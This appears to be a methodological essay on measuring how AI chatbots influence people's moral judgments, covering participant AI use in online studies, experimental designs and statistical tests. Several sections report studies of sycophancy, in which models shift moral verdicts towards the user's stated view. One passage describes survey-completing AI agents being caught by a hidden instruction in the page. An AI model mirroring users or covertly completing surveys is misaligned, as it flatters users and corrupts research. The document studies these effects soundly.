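The best evidence on how often participants in online studies use AI comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the chat histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and matched the timestamps to their Prolific records. The data covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once, it contributed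 to only 1% of submissions, with no detectable increase over the three years. Five percent of the workers made 64% of the assisted submissions.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found much higher rates of suspected AI use in a survey about drones and privacy run in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use by 8% of participants in the standard version on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The 8% is four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Their survey asked for written answers, and they counted anyone who seemed to have used AI for at least one of them, whereas Sehgal and colleagues averaged over every sort of study.

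The 1% could be too low, because 76.5% of the 408 workers also used other AI services at least monthly, and the researchers couldn't see those conversations. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because they studied only regular ChatGPT users. What matters for the invented example is how much difference these rates would make:

| Share of people using AI to answer | Control group, if the AI persuades them as in the AI arm | Control group, if they copy an AI that endorses the verdict | Measured AI influence |
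|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55.2% | 55.5% | 14.9 points |
| 8% | 56.2% | 58.6% | 13.8 points |
| 30% | 59.5% | 68.5% | 10.5 points |
| 84% | 67.6% | 92.8% | 2.4 points |

The error is much smaller than ordinary sampling error at 1%, but at 84% it would make a study useless. The 84% row is a worst case, since someone who uses AI for a written answer may still move the slider themselves. Real distortions don't have to follow the formula. Sehgal and colleagues cite one simulation in which 10% assistance shrank a treatment effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, which exactly matches the factor of 1 − c above, but they also cite another that projected an inflation of 2.3 percentage points at 4.4% assistance.

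ChatGPT use may be higher than 1% in a moral experiment on Prolific, however. People used it more often in longer and better-paid studies, and an experiment with a long conversation and a written explanation is likely to be both. In 55% of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT helped with a personal or subjective answer, such as an attitude or an evaluation.

### Catching AI use, or preventing it

Xu and Malkin looked for AI use mainly by tracking copying and pasting. They flagged people who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, people who pasted something for every open question, and people who admitted using AI. Two human raters who judged the answers by eye mostly agreed with these flags, but they suspected six unflagged people and cleared 11 flagged ones. Xu and Malkin had no way to establish which answers came from an AI, so they could not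 tell whether the flags or the raters were right in these cases.

Silly questions produced some of the more revealing evidence. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other participants. When asked the shape of a red ball, the suspected users mostly wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while the others mostly wrote "round" or "circle". These patterns will probably change with the next generation of models.

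The bigger problem for a moral study is that its main question usually asks for a rating or a yes or no, so a participant can read a chatbot's opinion and answer without pasting anything. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included help with fixed-format answers, but Prolific's own detector checks only open-ended questions. Self-reports don't solve this either, since none of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants admitted to using AI.

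AI agents that complete the whole survey leave different traces. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine agents through the same survey 40 times each. No single check caught all nine, though each agent failed at least one. Recording paste attempts exposed two commercial agents on every run but none of the free ones, which were caught by a hidden instruction in the page. Written answers separated the agents from humans best, so asking for a short explanation is worthwhile even if the researchers only need the rating, though it may tempt some people to open a chatbot.

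Cost may not keep these programs rare. The commercial models cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey, and three free, downloadable models cost only the electricity to run them if the user already had suitable hardware. The human participants in the same survey had earned 75 pence each.

Asking people not to use AI is easy, and Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants they asked. They flagged only four in the comparison group, though, so the difference could be chance. In a crowdsourcing experiment that Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, up to 24% of people used a language model after being asked not to. Blocking copy and paste is riskier. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave low-quality answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question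 about data policies.

A supervised session, in a laboratory or over video, is more reliable because somebody can see whether the participant opens a chatbot. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, puts supervised settings and those that verify identity at lower risk. But supervision costs more, and Gordon told Retraction Watch that in-person samples are usually less diverse than online ones. People may also give more respectable answers to a moral question when a researcher is watching. And supervision covers only the session itself, so a control group asked to reflect for a week could still use chatbots at home.

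### People who met AI before the study

Supervising a control group during a study can't undo the influence of AI text its members have already read. In September 2026, 63% of 500 Prolific workers told Sehgal and colleagues that they used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 32% said at least daily. The general public may use it less, but many experiments recruit Prolific workers.

Few of them will have asked about any particular dilemma, so c for a single question should be far below 63%. General habits of thought could still carry over. If an AI regularly tells someone that trust matters more than money, they may apply that idea to a question that has never been put to an AI. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, a set of experiments from 2024, found that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves. Rilla,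 Werner and colleagues call this carry-over residual spillover, and cite evidence that people's spoken language has shifted since ChatGPT's release.

Researchers could recruit people who rarely use AI as a control group, but these people are likely to differ from regular users in other ways. They may be older, less interested in technology or more wary of companies, and some may avoid AI for moral reasons. In the invented example, suppose 70% of people use AI regularly and 58% of them would endorse the verdict without it, compared with 48% of non-users. The average is still 55%, but a researcher whose control group contained only non-users would get 48% and put AI influence at 22 points instead of 15. Adjusting for age and education would help, but only with differences the researcher had measured. Non-users are also exposed to AI indirectly, through friends who use it and articles written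 with its help.

Surveys from before late 2022 avoid all of this because ChatGPT didn't exist yet. But their use is limited because moral opinions also change for other reasons, including wars, court rulings and the arrival of younger respondents. These surveys also usually record a quick first answer, so their results can be compared with the invented 40% at the start but not with the 55% after reflection. And an AI that learned from the published results may just be repeating public opinion.

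The remaining option is to write a question so new that no AI view of it can have spread. Shu and colleagues similarly chose events that few Americans know about. Karell, one of the researchers, says in Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026) that they would probably have found no effect with familiar events, such as the attacks of September 11, because people already hold firm views on them. So a new question gives a cleaner control group but probably a larger estimate of AI influence than a familiar question would. It also doesn't stop participants from asking a chatbot during the survey and getting an answer in seconds.

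A test of independent convergence needs a comparison group without AI, because answers given with AI would include the influence that the test is supposed to exclude. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* raises the possibility that AI use should sometimes count as part of how people ordinarily answer, which makes sense for a poll meant to describe current opinion.

### Feedback between people and models

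Contamination may also build up over time. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users and then learn from those users again. Each side takes the other's agreement as new evidence, and the group becomes confident in a belief it never properly tested.

In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person gathers noisy evidence and tells the AI what they believe, and the AI combines these beliefs and reports back. People treat the report as independent, although it already contains their own opinion, so they count the same evidence twice. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much as their own. The group fails to settle on the true value if

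(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the left side is 4, and the group locks in a false belief. With both weights at 0.05, it is 0.25, and the group finds the truth. Qiu and colleagues note that the weight on each person tends to fall as the group grows, so a population of millions may not meet the condition as easily as its size suggests. The people in the model also never talk to one another or notice the loop.

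To look for the loop in practice, the researchers analysed 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and early versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards after each of three model updates, as the hypothesis predicts if newer models learned from more recent users. Over the whole period, though, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers compared each of the heaviest users with themselves, they found declines on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant.

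These data can show that what people typed changed around the time of an update, but not why. An updated model may be better at some tasks, so people may bring it different ones. Messages are also an imperfect guide to beliefs, since a student who asks for help with an essay on abortion may not reveal their own view. The study had no comparison group of people without a chatbot. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and say they don't know what caused the drops.

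One proposed improvement is a browser extension that changes what the chatbot tells a randomly chosen group of users. This would randomize the everyday exposure that ordinary control groups can't remove. Researchers could, for instance, hide the AI's verdicts on moral questions from half the users for several months and then survey everyone. Both groups would already have used AI for years, so the experiment would measure the AI's influence during those months, not its total influence.

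## Measuring what people thought beforehand

Agreement with an AI can also come from mirroring, where the AI has copied the person. In the invented example, 40% of people endorse the verdict at the start. Suppose everyone tells the AI what they think before asking for its opinion. The AI would give the verdict to anyone who kept quiet, but with half of the people who reject it, the AI changes sides and agrees with them. The share of people who agree with what their AI told them is then

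40% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%

This matches the figure in the AI arm of the example, but here nobody has changed their mind. Only 40% endorse the verdict itself, the same share as at the start. A researcher who asked people at the end whether they agreed with the AI would miss this.

An AI can mirror its user's view, whether the user states it ("I think I should keep the promise") or only hints at it. AI researchers call this sycophancy. A common explanation is that developers train models on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. An AI can also mirror majority opinion that it learned in training, even if the user reveals no view.

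### Fixing the verdict before anyone sees it

To rule out the AI mirroring the user, researchers first record each participant's baseline, the judgment they make before any contact with the AI's view. They then put the question to the AI in a new session with no earlier messages, saved memories or personal profile, and word it so that it gives no hint about any participant. They save the exact answer, the model's version and the date before showing the same text to everyone in the AI arm.

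An AI can answer the same question differently each time, so one session isn't enough to establish its verdict. If it gives the same verdict in only 18 of 33 sessions, it has no stable verdict to test. Researchers should also fix the wording of the question and the number of sessions in advance. Otherwise, someone who has seen the baselines could keep asking until the AI gives a convenient answer.

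None of this removes the influence of majority opinion that the AI learned in training. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing questions on which the AI disagrees with most people's baseline answers. In the invented example, 60% reject the verdict at the start, so an AI that copied this population's majority would have given the opposite answer. The AI could still have copied a majority elsewhere, such as among people who write a lot online.

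Comparing an AI's verdicts with baselines on hundreds of questions would show how often it agrees with the majority, but not why. For example, an AI and the public might both oppose cruelty for good reasons. To measure the effect of training directly, a developer would have to train copies of a model on sets of texts that differ in what most of the writers believe.

### Randomizing what the user says

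Mirroring of the user is much easier to measure. Researchers give the AI the same dilemma many times, randomly vary which view the user states, and record how often the verdict changes:

mirroring = P(AI gives the verdict | user favours it) − P(AI gives the verdict | user opposes it)

If an AI gives the same verdict to 80 of 100 invented users who favour it and 50 of 100 who oppose it, mirroring is 30 percentage points. A third group of conversations, in which the user states no view, shows whether the AI shifts more towards one side than the other.

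Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, ran 48,000 such conversations with four models. In each one, a scripted user, not a real person, described one of 200 dilemmas, gave one reason for an action and one against it, and asked what to do. In a third of the conversations the user said early on that they should take the action, in another third that they shouldn't, and in the rest they gave no view. Another AI scored the final advice from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do). Two people checked a sample of these scores, and 86% matched exactly.

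GPT-5.4 Pro and two Gemini models moved towards the user's view by between 0.04 and 0.13 points on average, or 2% to 6.5% of the length of the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 did not shift significantly. These percentages measure how far the models' answers moved, not how often their verdicts reversed. Some shifts on single dilemmas were much larger, at up to 1.5 points, so an experiment that uses only one dilemma should test mirroring on that dilemma.

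Depending on the model, 13% to 22% of verdicts also flipped when the user gave the same two reasons in the opposite order. Verdicts tended to favour whichever reason came last, especially when the user sent the reasons in separate messages. A user who saves their favourite reason for the end could therefore steer the AI without stating a view.

Mirroring also affected the models' arguments. When the user had stated a view, the models were more likely to use language that justified it, such as telling the user they could proceed with a "clear conscience". Researchers therefore need to keep the argument fixed as well as the verdict.

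Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues (2026), in *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, measured mirroring in three sizes of GPT-5.4, again without real users. They used 25 ambiguous scenarios written by an AI. In one, a financial analyst prepares a budget report with unapproved software because he thinks it makes fewer errors. The models rated how acceptable each act was, from −5 to 5. In each session, the user either stated no view or gave a rating of −5, −2, 2 or 5. The researchers ran every version 33 times.

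If B is the model's average rating when the user states no view, I is its average when the user does, and T is the user's own rating, then

sycophancy = |B − T| − |I − T|

The result is positive if the model's rating moved closer to the user's. In scenarios about care and harm, for example, the largest model's average rating fell from −2.35 to −3.79 when the user's rating was −5. The gap between them shrank by 1.44 points, from 2.65 to 1.21.

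All three models' ratings moved towards disapproval when users strongly disapproved, by between 0.6 and 3.8 points depending on the model and the type of scenario. The ratings hardly moved when users strongly approved, even though most started below zero and had more room to rise than to fall. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training may make models more likely to become cautious than permissive.

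Some of Zhou and colleagues' figures appear to have the wrong sign. When the user's rating is 5, the top of the scale, the formula reduces to I − B. The largest model's average for care and harm rose from −2.35 to −2.03, a shift of 0.32 points towards the user, but they report it as movement away. The signs are also reversed for that model's other four types of scenario. The corrected shifts are small, so strong approval still seems to have had less effect than strong disapproval.

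The cause of the larger shifts is less clear, because the strongly worded statements also claimed a "clear consensus". The models may have been following the user, the supposed majority or both. Researchers could find out by randomizing the user's view and the claimed consensus separately. Even then, they would learn how the models respond when someone mentions a majority, not how much common opinion the models absorbed in training.

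### When the AI gives way during a conversation

In a live conversation, an AI's position can shift towards the user's, which can't happen with a fixed text. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues studied this with 266 people in the United States. Each person gave their opinion on one of 50 controversial questions, such as whether high schools should require community service. GPT-4o then argued the opposite side for at least ten minutes, in some cases with access to the person's age, education and earlier answers. A control group read an opposing statement, also written by an AI, and could search the web.

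On a five-point scale, people's opinions changed by an average of 0.87 points after talking to the standard chatbot and 0.93 after talking to the personalized one. Neither change differed significantly from the control group's 0.75. GPT-4o's stated position changed more than people's opinions did, by 1.19 points with the standard chatbot and 1.48 with the personalized one.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that human opinions barely shifted, but their control group had also read an AI's case for the other side. The experiment therefore shows that conversation added little to reading, not that the AI's arguments had little influence. The researchers also counted the size of each change and ignored its direction. If one person moves a point towards the AI and another moves a point away, the average change is one point, although the group's average opinion hasn't moved. Some of the control group's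 average change of 0.75 may come from people answering slightly differently the second time.

GPT-4o's shift isn't clear evidence that it abandoned its own verdict either, because the researchers had told it which side to take. The standard chatbot also started about 3.5 points from the user, out of a possible 4, so almost any change would bring it closer. Still, that distance fell to about 1.7 points, and in most conversations the chatbot moved more than the user did. Anyone who measured agreement only at the end would attribute the AI's changes to people. After a live conversation, researchers should compare people's final judgments with the frozen verdict, not with the AI's last message.

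### What the first question does to later answers

Asking for a baseline can change the answers that follow. Someone who has just said that the seller may break the promise might repeat that answer to look consistent, even if the AI's argument has persuaded them. Asking the same question before and after an argument also makes it easy for participants to guess that the study is about persuasion. McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011), in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, warn that early questions can change how receptive people are to the treatment and can also affect the control group's behaviour.

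The Solomon four-group design measures these effects. Researchers randomly assign people to meet the AI's argument or not, and within each group they ask only half for a baseline. Everyone answers the final question. The top row of this table uses the figures from the invented example, and the bottom row adds two more invented results:

| | Endorsement with AI | Endorsement without AI | AI influence |
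|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline first | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| No baseline | 76% | 57% | 19 points |

Among people who had no contact with the AI, the early question lowered endorsement by 2 points. *Promoting coping competence for psychological stressors in nursing training*, which applied the design to classes of nursing students, uses this comparison to estimate the effects of practice and memory. To find out whether the baseline also changed the AI's influence, researchers subtract one row from the other:

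(70 − 55) − (76 − 57) = −4

In this example, the AI swayed people slightly less when they had answered first. But the estimate combines the sampling error of four groups. With 1,000 people in each, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points, so the 4-point difference could easily be chance. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take roughly 2,100 people per group. If the baseline seems to make little difference, researchers can still make use of the extra participants by pooling both rows to estimate the AI's influence.

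The design also works without a group that receives no message. *Awareness, Understanding and HIV Stigma in Response to Undetectable = Untransmittable Messages*, an online experiment in the United Kingdom, compared two ways of framing the same health message and asked only some participants questions beforehand. A moral study could do the same with an AI that argues for the verdict and one that argues against it.

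Another solution is to record the baseline weeks earlier, so that people are less likely to remember their answer or connect it with the later study. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues did this in one of their two experiments on AI writing assistants, which had 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments.

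In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing. Some had an autocomplete tool, based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, that suggested phrases in favour of the tests. Others wrote alone or read a list of the AI's arguments first. The researchers hid the question about testing among unrelated ones and compared the groups' final opinions. On a five-point scale, people with the autocomplete tool were nearly half a point more favourable to the tests than those who wrote alone. Reading the list had a smaller effect. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of tool users who accepted none of its suggestions.

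In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, felons' voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time GPT-4 supplied the suggestions. People's opinions moved from their baselines towards the AI's side, but not in the control group. Telling people that the tool was biased, whether before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect.

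The first experiment found an effect by comparing final opinions alone, so an early question is unlikely to explain the whole result. But the two experiments used different topics and models, so comparing their effects can't replace a Solomon design. A baseline taken weeks ahead also gives people time to drop out, follow the news or ask a chatbot about the same issue. A control group shows how much opinions drift over those weeks.

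### When the first answer decides what the AI argues

Using baseline ratings to choose which side the AI takes, as Teng and colleagues did, can make the AI's influence look larger than it is. Their chatbot pushed low ratings of immorality up and high ratings down, and some of that movement would have happened without the chatbot.

Every rating is partly accidental. A participant may misread a sentence, be in an unusually forgiving mood or press the wrong key. Very low ratings are more likely than others to include an accident that lowered them, so the same people's next ratings tend to be closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and its expected size is easy to calculate:

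expected second rating = mean + r × (first rating − mean)

Here r is the retest reliability, the correlation between two sets of ratings when nothing happens between them to change people's minds. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to the others.

Teng and colleagues recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, whose average age was about 23. Each person rated eight acts on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They talked to the persuasive chatbot about four of the acts, for five minutes each. After rating the other four, they chatted about harmless subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated every act again right after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the acts a third time about two weeks later.

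The low ratings started at an average of 3.19. The average first rating was about 6. Teng and colleagues don't report a retest reliability, but if it was 0.8, the expected second rating without any persuasion is

6 + 0.8 × (3.19 − 6) = 3.75

The observed average was 4.44, so regression would explain 0.56 of the 1.25-point rise, and the chatbot or some other cause would explain the remaining 0.69. If the reliability was only about 0.56, regression could explain the entire rise. The same people's high ratings fell from 7.49 to 7.10. With a reliability of 0.8, regression alone would lower them to 7.20, so it could account for most of that fall.

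Teng and colleagues reply that their control analyses rule out this explanation. They split the ratings from the harmless conversations into those above 5 and those below 5, then compared each set with the ratings the chatbot had tried to move in the matching direction. Ratings had changed immediately after the persuasive conversations but not after the harmless ones. The difference was significant for strictness (p = 0.008) and narrowly significant for leniency (p = 0.045).

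This is fairly good evidence that regression didn't cause the immediate shifts. People can remember a rating they gave five minutes ago, so short-term reliability may have been well above 0.8. However, only the persuasive conversations were about the acts, so five minutes of thinking about the manager and the relative might have changed some ratings without any persuasion from the chatbot.

The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Two weeks later, the low ratings averaged 4.67 and the high ones 6.97, so neither had returned to where it started. But the control analysis compares the second ratings with the third, and never the first with the third. Between the second and third ratings, the high control ratings fell significantly, which Teng and colleagues themselves attribute to regression, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The controls were therefore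 catching up. A test of lasting influence would compare the whole change in each group:

lasting influence = (third − first rating, persuaded) − (third − first rating, similar controls)

Teng and colleagues don't report this comparison. They also claim the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not significant.

Their overall persuasion score has a related flaw. After persuasive conversations, any movement in the chatbot's direction counts as positive, which in practice means movement towards the middle of the scale. After harmless conversations, only increases count as positive. The score then divides each change by the first rating. If one person's ratings of 8 and 2 each drifted a point towards the middle without any persuasion, the score would be (1/8 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.31 in the persuasive condition but (−1/8 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.19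 in the control condition.

Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, but the results were inconsistent. The overall punishment score was higher after persuasive conversations than after harmless ones, but the difference had disappeared two weeks later. When the chatbot argued for strictness, however, the increase became significant only at the follow-up. Arguments for leniency had no significant effect. Teng and colleagues point out that they had instructed the chatbot to change ratings of immorality, not punishment, and that punishment is a separate judgment. With so few participants, chance could also explain the pattern.

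Choosing the AI's side at random avoids most of these problems. If researchers want the AI to oppose each person's view, they can take two baselines on different days, use the first to choose its side, and measure change from the second. In the calculation above, the second baseline would average about 3.75, and without persuasion the next rating should too.

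## Separating the reasons from the verdict

An AI's argument contains a verdict and reasons for it. In the invented example, the whole argument raises endorsement from 55% to 70%. A control group shows that the argument caused the rise, but not whether people found the reasons convincing or just trusted the AI. To find out, researchers can give some people only the verdict and others only the reasons.

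### Four groups instead of two

This is called the four-cell design. Researchers randomly assign each participant to an arm that gets no AI material, the AI's verdict alone ("I recommend keeping the promise"), its reasons alone, or both. Two more invented results complete the example:

| | Without the verdict | With the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Without the reasons | 55% | 66% |
| With the reasons | 60% | 70% |

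The verdict alone adds 11 points and the reasons alone add 5. Together they add 15, one point less than the sum. Statisticians call this gap the interaction:

70 − 66 − 60 + 55 = −1

A small shortfall is what we should expect if the verdict and the reasons work separately but sometimes reach the same person. Without the AI, 45% of people reject the verdict. Hearing it wins over 11 of those 45, which leaves 34/45 of them, and reading the reasons wins over 5, which leaves 40/45. If the two effects are independent, the share who still reject the verdict after getting both is

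45% × (34/45) × (40/45) = 30.2%

That puts endorsement at 69.8%, almost exactly the invented 70%.

Because of the overlap, there is no single correct way to divide the 15 points between the reasons and the verdict. The reasons add 5 points for people who haven't seen the verdict and 4 for people who have. Researchers often report the average effect, which is 4.5 points for the reasons and 10.5 for the verdict. The averages use all four arms, so they are more precise than the separate estimates. With 1,000 people in each arm, each average has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. The interaction has the same 6-point margin as the comparison in the Solomon design, so the estimated interaction of −1 can't be distinguished from zero.

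The 11 points measure the effect of the bare verdict, and deference is only one possible cause. Someone who reads "keep the promise" may start to wonder why, and think of the uncle's feelings without any help. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* offers some support for this possibility. In its three experiments, which had 165, 249 and 503 participants according to PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, participants were asked either to think about reasons for their answers or to rely on intuition. Those who thought about reasons became more sensitive to moral norms, although nobody had given them a verdict or an argument. A bare verdict could prompt the same kind of thinking. It could also produce a demand effect, or put off people who dislike taking moral advice from a machine.

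### Does an argument add anything to advice?

In May 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl ran a follow-up to their first ChatGPT experiment to test whether the chatbot's arguments mattered. *Justification optional* (2026) reports the results from 1,269 people, who each read advice about a dilemma in which saving several people means sacrificing someone else. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice favoured the sacrifice, whether it came with a short argument, and whether they attributed it to ChatGPT or to a moral advisor, which produced eight groups.

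When ChatGPT's advice came with an argument, 70% of people agreed with it, compared with 77% when it came without one. The difference was not statistically significant, and an argument didn't make the moral advisor's advice more persuasive either. *Justification optional* suggests that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. Someone who finds both options terrible may be relieved to have the choice made for them, and may not much care about the advisor's reasons. If so, people's willingness to follow the advice has little to do with AI as such, though chatbots make advice much easier to get.

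The experiment used the early 2023 version of ChatGPT, and its arguments were short. The advice with an argument was also longer than the advice without one, so the two versions differed in more than their reasons.

Landes and colleagues dealt with the length problem in their third experiment. In it, 663 British participants exchanged messages with a chatbot called AdviceAI, which then advised them to break the promise to the uncle and sell the laptop for $300. They tested only this selfish advice because it had influenced people more in their previous experiment. One group read the advice with good reasons. A second group read only the recommendation, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma that made the text equally long. The third group read the advice with absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated, and that fortune-telling squirrels favour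 the higher price.

The bare recommendation moved people 6.9 points towards selling on the 100-point scale. Good reasons moved them about 9.9 points, inferred from the 8.4-point average across these two arms. The difference was not statistically significant. Absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points the other way, towards keeping the promise.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to moral advice when it "seems good enough", accepting the recommendation unless something in the text makes them suspicious. This explains why good reasons hardly helped while absurd ones backfired. It also fits participants' own accounts. Those who had read good reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink their answer, but their answers hadn't shifted significantly further.

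The absurd reasons are an extreme test, though, because people can tell that an AI that brings up fortune-telling squirrels is malfunctioning without weighing its argument. A real AI is much more likely to give a reason that sounds sensible but has little to do with the question, such as that laptops lose value quickly. A study arm with reasons like that would show how closely people check the reasons they are given. If they followed the advice as readily as before, their standard for a "good enough" reason would be very low.

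### An experiment that found the opposite

In the Russian experiment by Venerina and colleagues, reasons appeared to matter a great deal. Participants answered 18 dilemmas after hearing a synthetic voice. They believed the voice was an AI, but a researcher was playing recordings. On 12 dilemmas, the voice gave an answer that most people would reject. In the arm with reasons, it added one or two sentences of justification, for example that an option would save more lives.

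A lower score on the researchers' index is supposed to mean more conformity. The average was 1.56 in the arm that heard only answers and 1.23 in the arm that also heard reasons (d = 0.80). With 41 and 42 people in the two arms, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from roughly 0.35 to 1.25, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The direction of the effect is harder to establish. Venerina and colleagues say the index measures how far a participant's answers were from those of the control group. But they had written the recordings to contradict the control group's answers, so anyone who followed the voice should have moved away from the control group and scored higher. If the index is as described, the lower score means that people who heard reasons conformed less. Perhaps the researchers measured the distance from the recorded answers and described the index wrongly,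 in which case their conclusion stands. It is also unclear how the average distance could exceed 1 when each dilemma had only two possible answers.

The arm that heard a unanimous group of people adds to the doubt. It had the lowest score, 1.12, which the researchers interpret as strong conformity. Yet 56% of the answers participants in this arm gave aloud differed from the ones they wrote down privately. If the index used the written answers, the low score could mean that people privately kept the ordinary view. The raw percentage of answers that matched the voice would show which interpretation is right.

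If the reasons did increase conformity, it was most likely because the verdicts were so unusual. In interviews, people who had heard only the verdicts described the AI as insufficiently trained or as a "soulless machine". An AI that gives a strange verdict without explanation seems to have made a mistake, while advice to sell a laptop to the highest bidder hardly needs explaining. This fits the "good enough" account if a surprising verdict is itself a warning sign that a reason can remove. Some people who heard the reasons also came to see the AI as knowledgeable about ethics. So the reasons may have increased deference, even though researchers include them to distinguish persuasion from deference.

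Other differences could matter too. The Russian participants heard a dozen odd verdicts in one session and may have lost patience with an AI that never explained itself. The messages with reasons were also longer. Researchers could test whether reasons help only surprising verdicts by having an AI give both ordinary and surprising ones, with and without reasons. If so, both sets of results could be right.

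### When "no significant difference" means no difference

A difference can fail to reach statistical significance because it doesn't exist or because the study was too small to detect it. Researchers can use equivalence testing to tell these apart. They first choose and preregister a margin, the largest difference they would ignore. They then run two tests, one of whether the true difference is above the margin's lower limit and one of whether it is below the upper limit. If each test allows a 5% chance of error, this amounts to calculating a 90% confidence interval and checking that all of it falls between those limits.

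The 70% and 77% from the ChatGPT groups can serve as an example. The preprint of the experiment, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), gives the two groups' combined size as 346 but doesn't give their separate sizes. A split of 166 people with an argument and 180 without reproduces its reported test results. On that split, 116 and 138 people agreed with the advice, and the difference is

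116/166 − 138/180 = 69.9% − 76.7% = −6.8 points

Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from sample to sample, is

√(0.699 × 0.301 / 166 + 0.767 × 0.233 / 180) = 0.048, or 4.8 points

The 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the difference, from −14.6 to 1.0 points. Its lower end is far below −5, so the result fails the equivalence test with a margin of 5 points either way. It would also fail with a margin of 10.

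However, it fails only because the argument may have made ChatGPT's advice considerably less persuasive. The argument is unlikely to have made the advice more persuasive by much over 1 point. Even the wider 95% interval, from −16.1 to 2.5, excludes the 4 points that reasons add to the verdict in the invented four-cell example. So the experiment gives weak evidence that the argument made no difference, and fairly good evidence that it didn't help. But as in their first experiment, the researchers excluded some people after they had read the advice, which could have made the two groups less comparable.

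The laptop experiment is too imprecise to show that people were responding to the recommendation and not to the reasons. The bare recommendation moved people 6.9 points, and good reasons moved them about 2.9 points further. The 90% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the averages and test results that Landes and colleagues report, is roughly −0.5 to 6.3 points. Good reasons may therefore have added nothing, or they may have nearly doubled the effect of the advice.

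Narrowing the range requires a large sample. If endorsement is near 70% and the true difference is zero, a study needs about 1,440 people in each of the two arms for an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. Even this margin is too wide if the reasons' full effect is only 4 points, as in the invented example, because that effect could still count as no difference.

### What the missing group would show

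None of the three experiments had an arm in which participants read the AI's reasons without its verdict. That arm is needed even if the verdict alone turns out to be as persuasive as the full argument. Suppose, in another invented result, that endorsement is 55% with no AI material, 66% with the verdict alone and 66% with both. Endorsement of 55% in the missing arm would indicate that the reasons had no effect. But if it were 66%, the reasons alone would be as persuasive as the verdict alone, and people who read the full argument might have been following its reasons.

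Landes and colleagues therefore go beyond their data when they say that appreciating the reasons wasn't what changed people's minds. People shown no reasons may well have deferred to the verdict, while people shown good reasons may have been persuaded by them, and the two groups could still have reached the same view.

Psychologists studied the effect of reasons given without a recommendation before chatbots became common. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) asked people to choose between two options in moral dilemmas. Participants then read reasons for their chosen option, the other option, or both, and chose again. They changed their decision slightly more often after reading only opposing reasons than after reading only supporting ones, but most people in every group kept their first answer. Participants also rated the reasons that supported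 their choice more favourably, whichever strategy they said they had used to decide.

This suggests that reasons alone have a modest effect, like the 5 points in the invented example. But people had already answered once, so a reasons-only arm with no earlier question could show a larger effect. The experiment also used reasons that researchers chose in 2018, and a current AI might find better ones.

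In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) got very different results with an AI. They asked 130 people in Japan to judge the switch and bridge dilemmas, then showed them a ChatGPT argument against whatever they had answered. About 32% reversed their judgment on the switch and 37% on the bridge. These reversals alone don't show that an AI's reasons succeed where the reasons in the 2018 experiment mostly failed.

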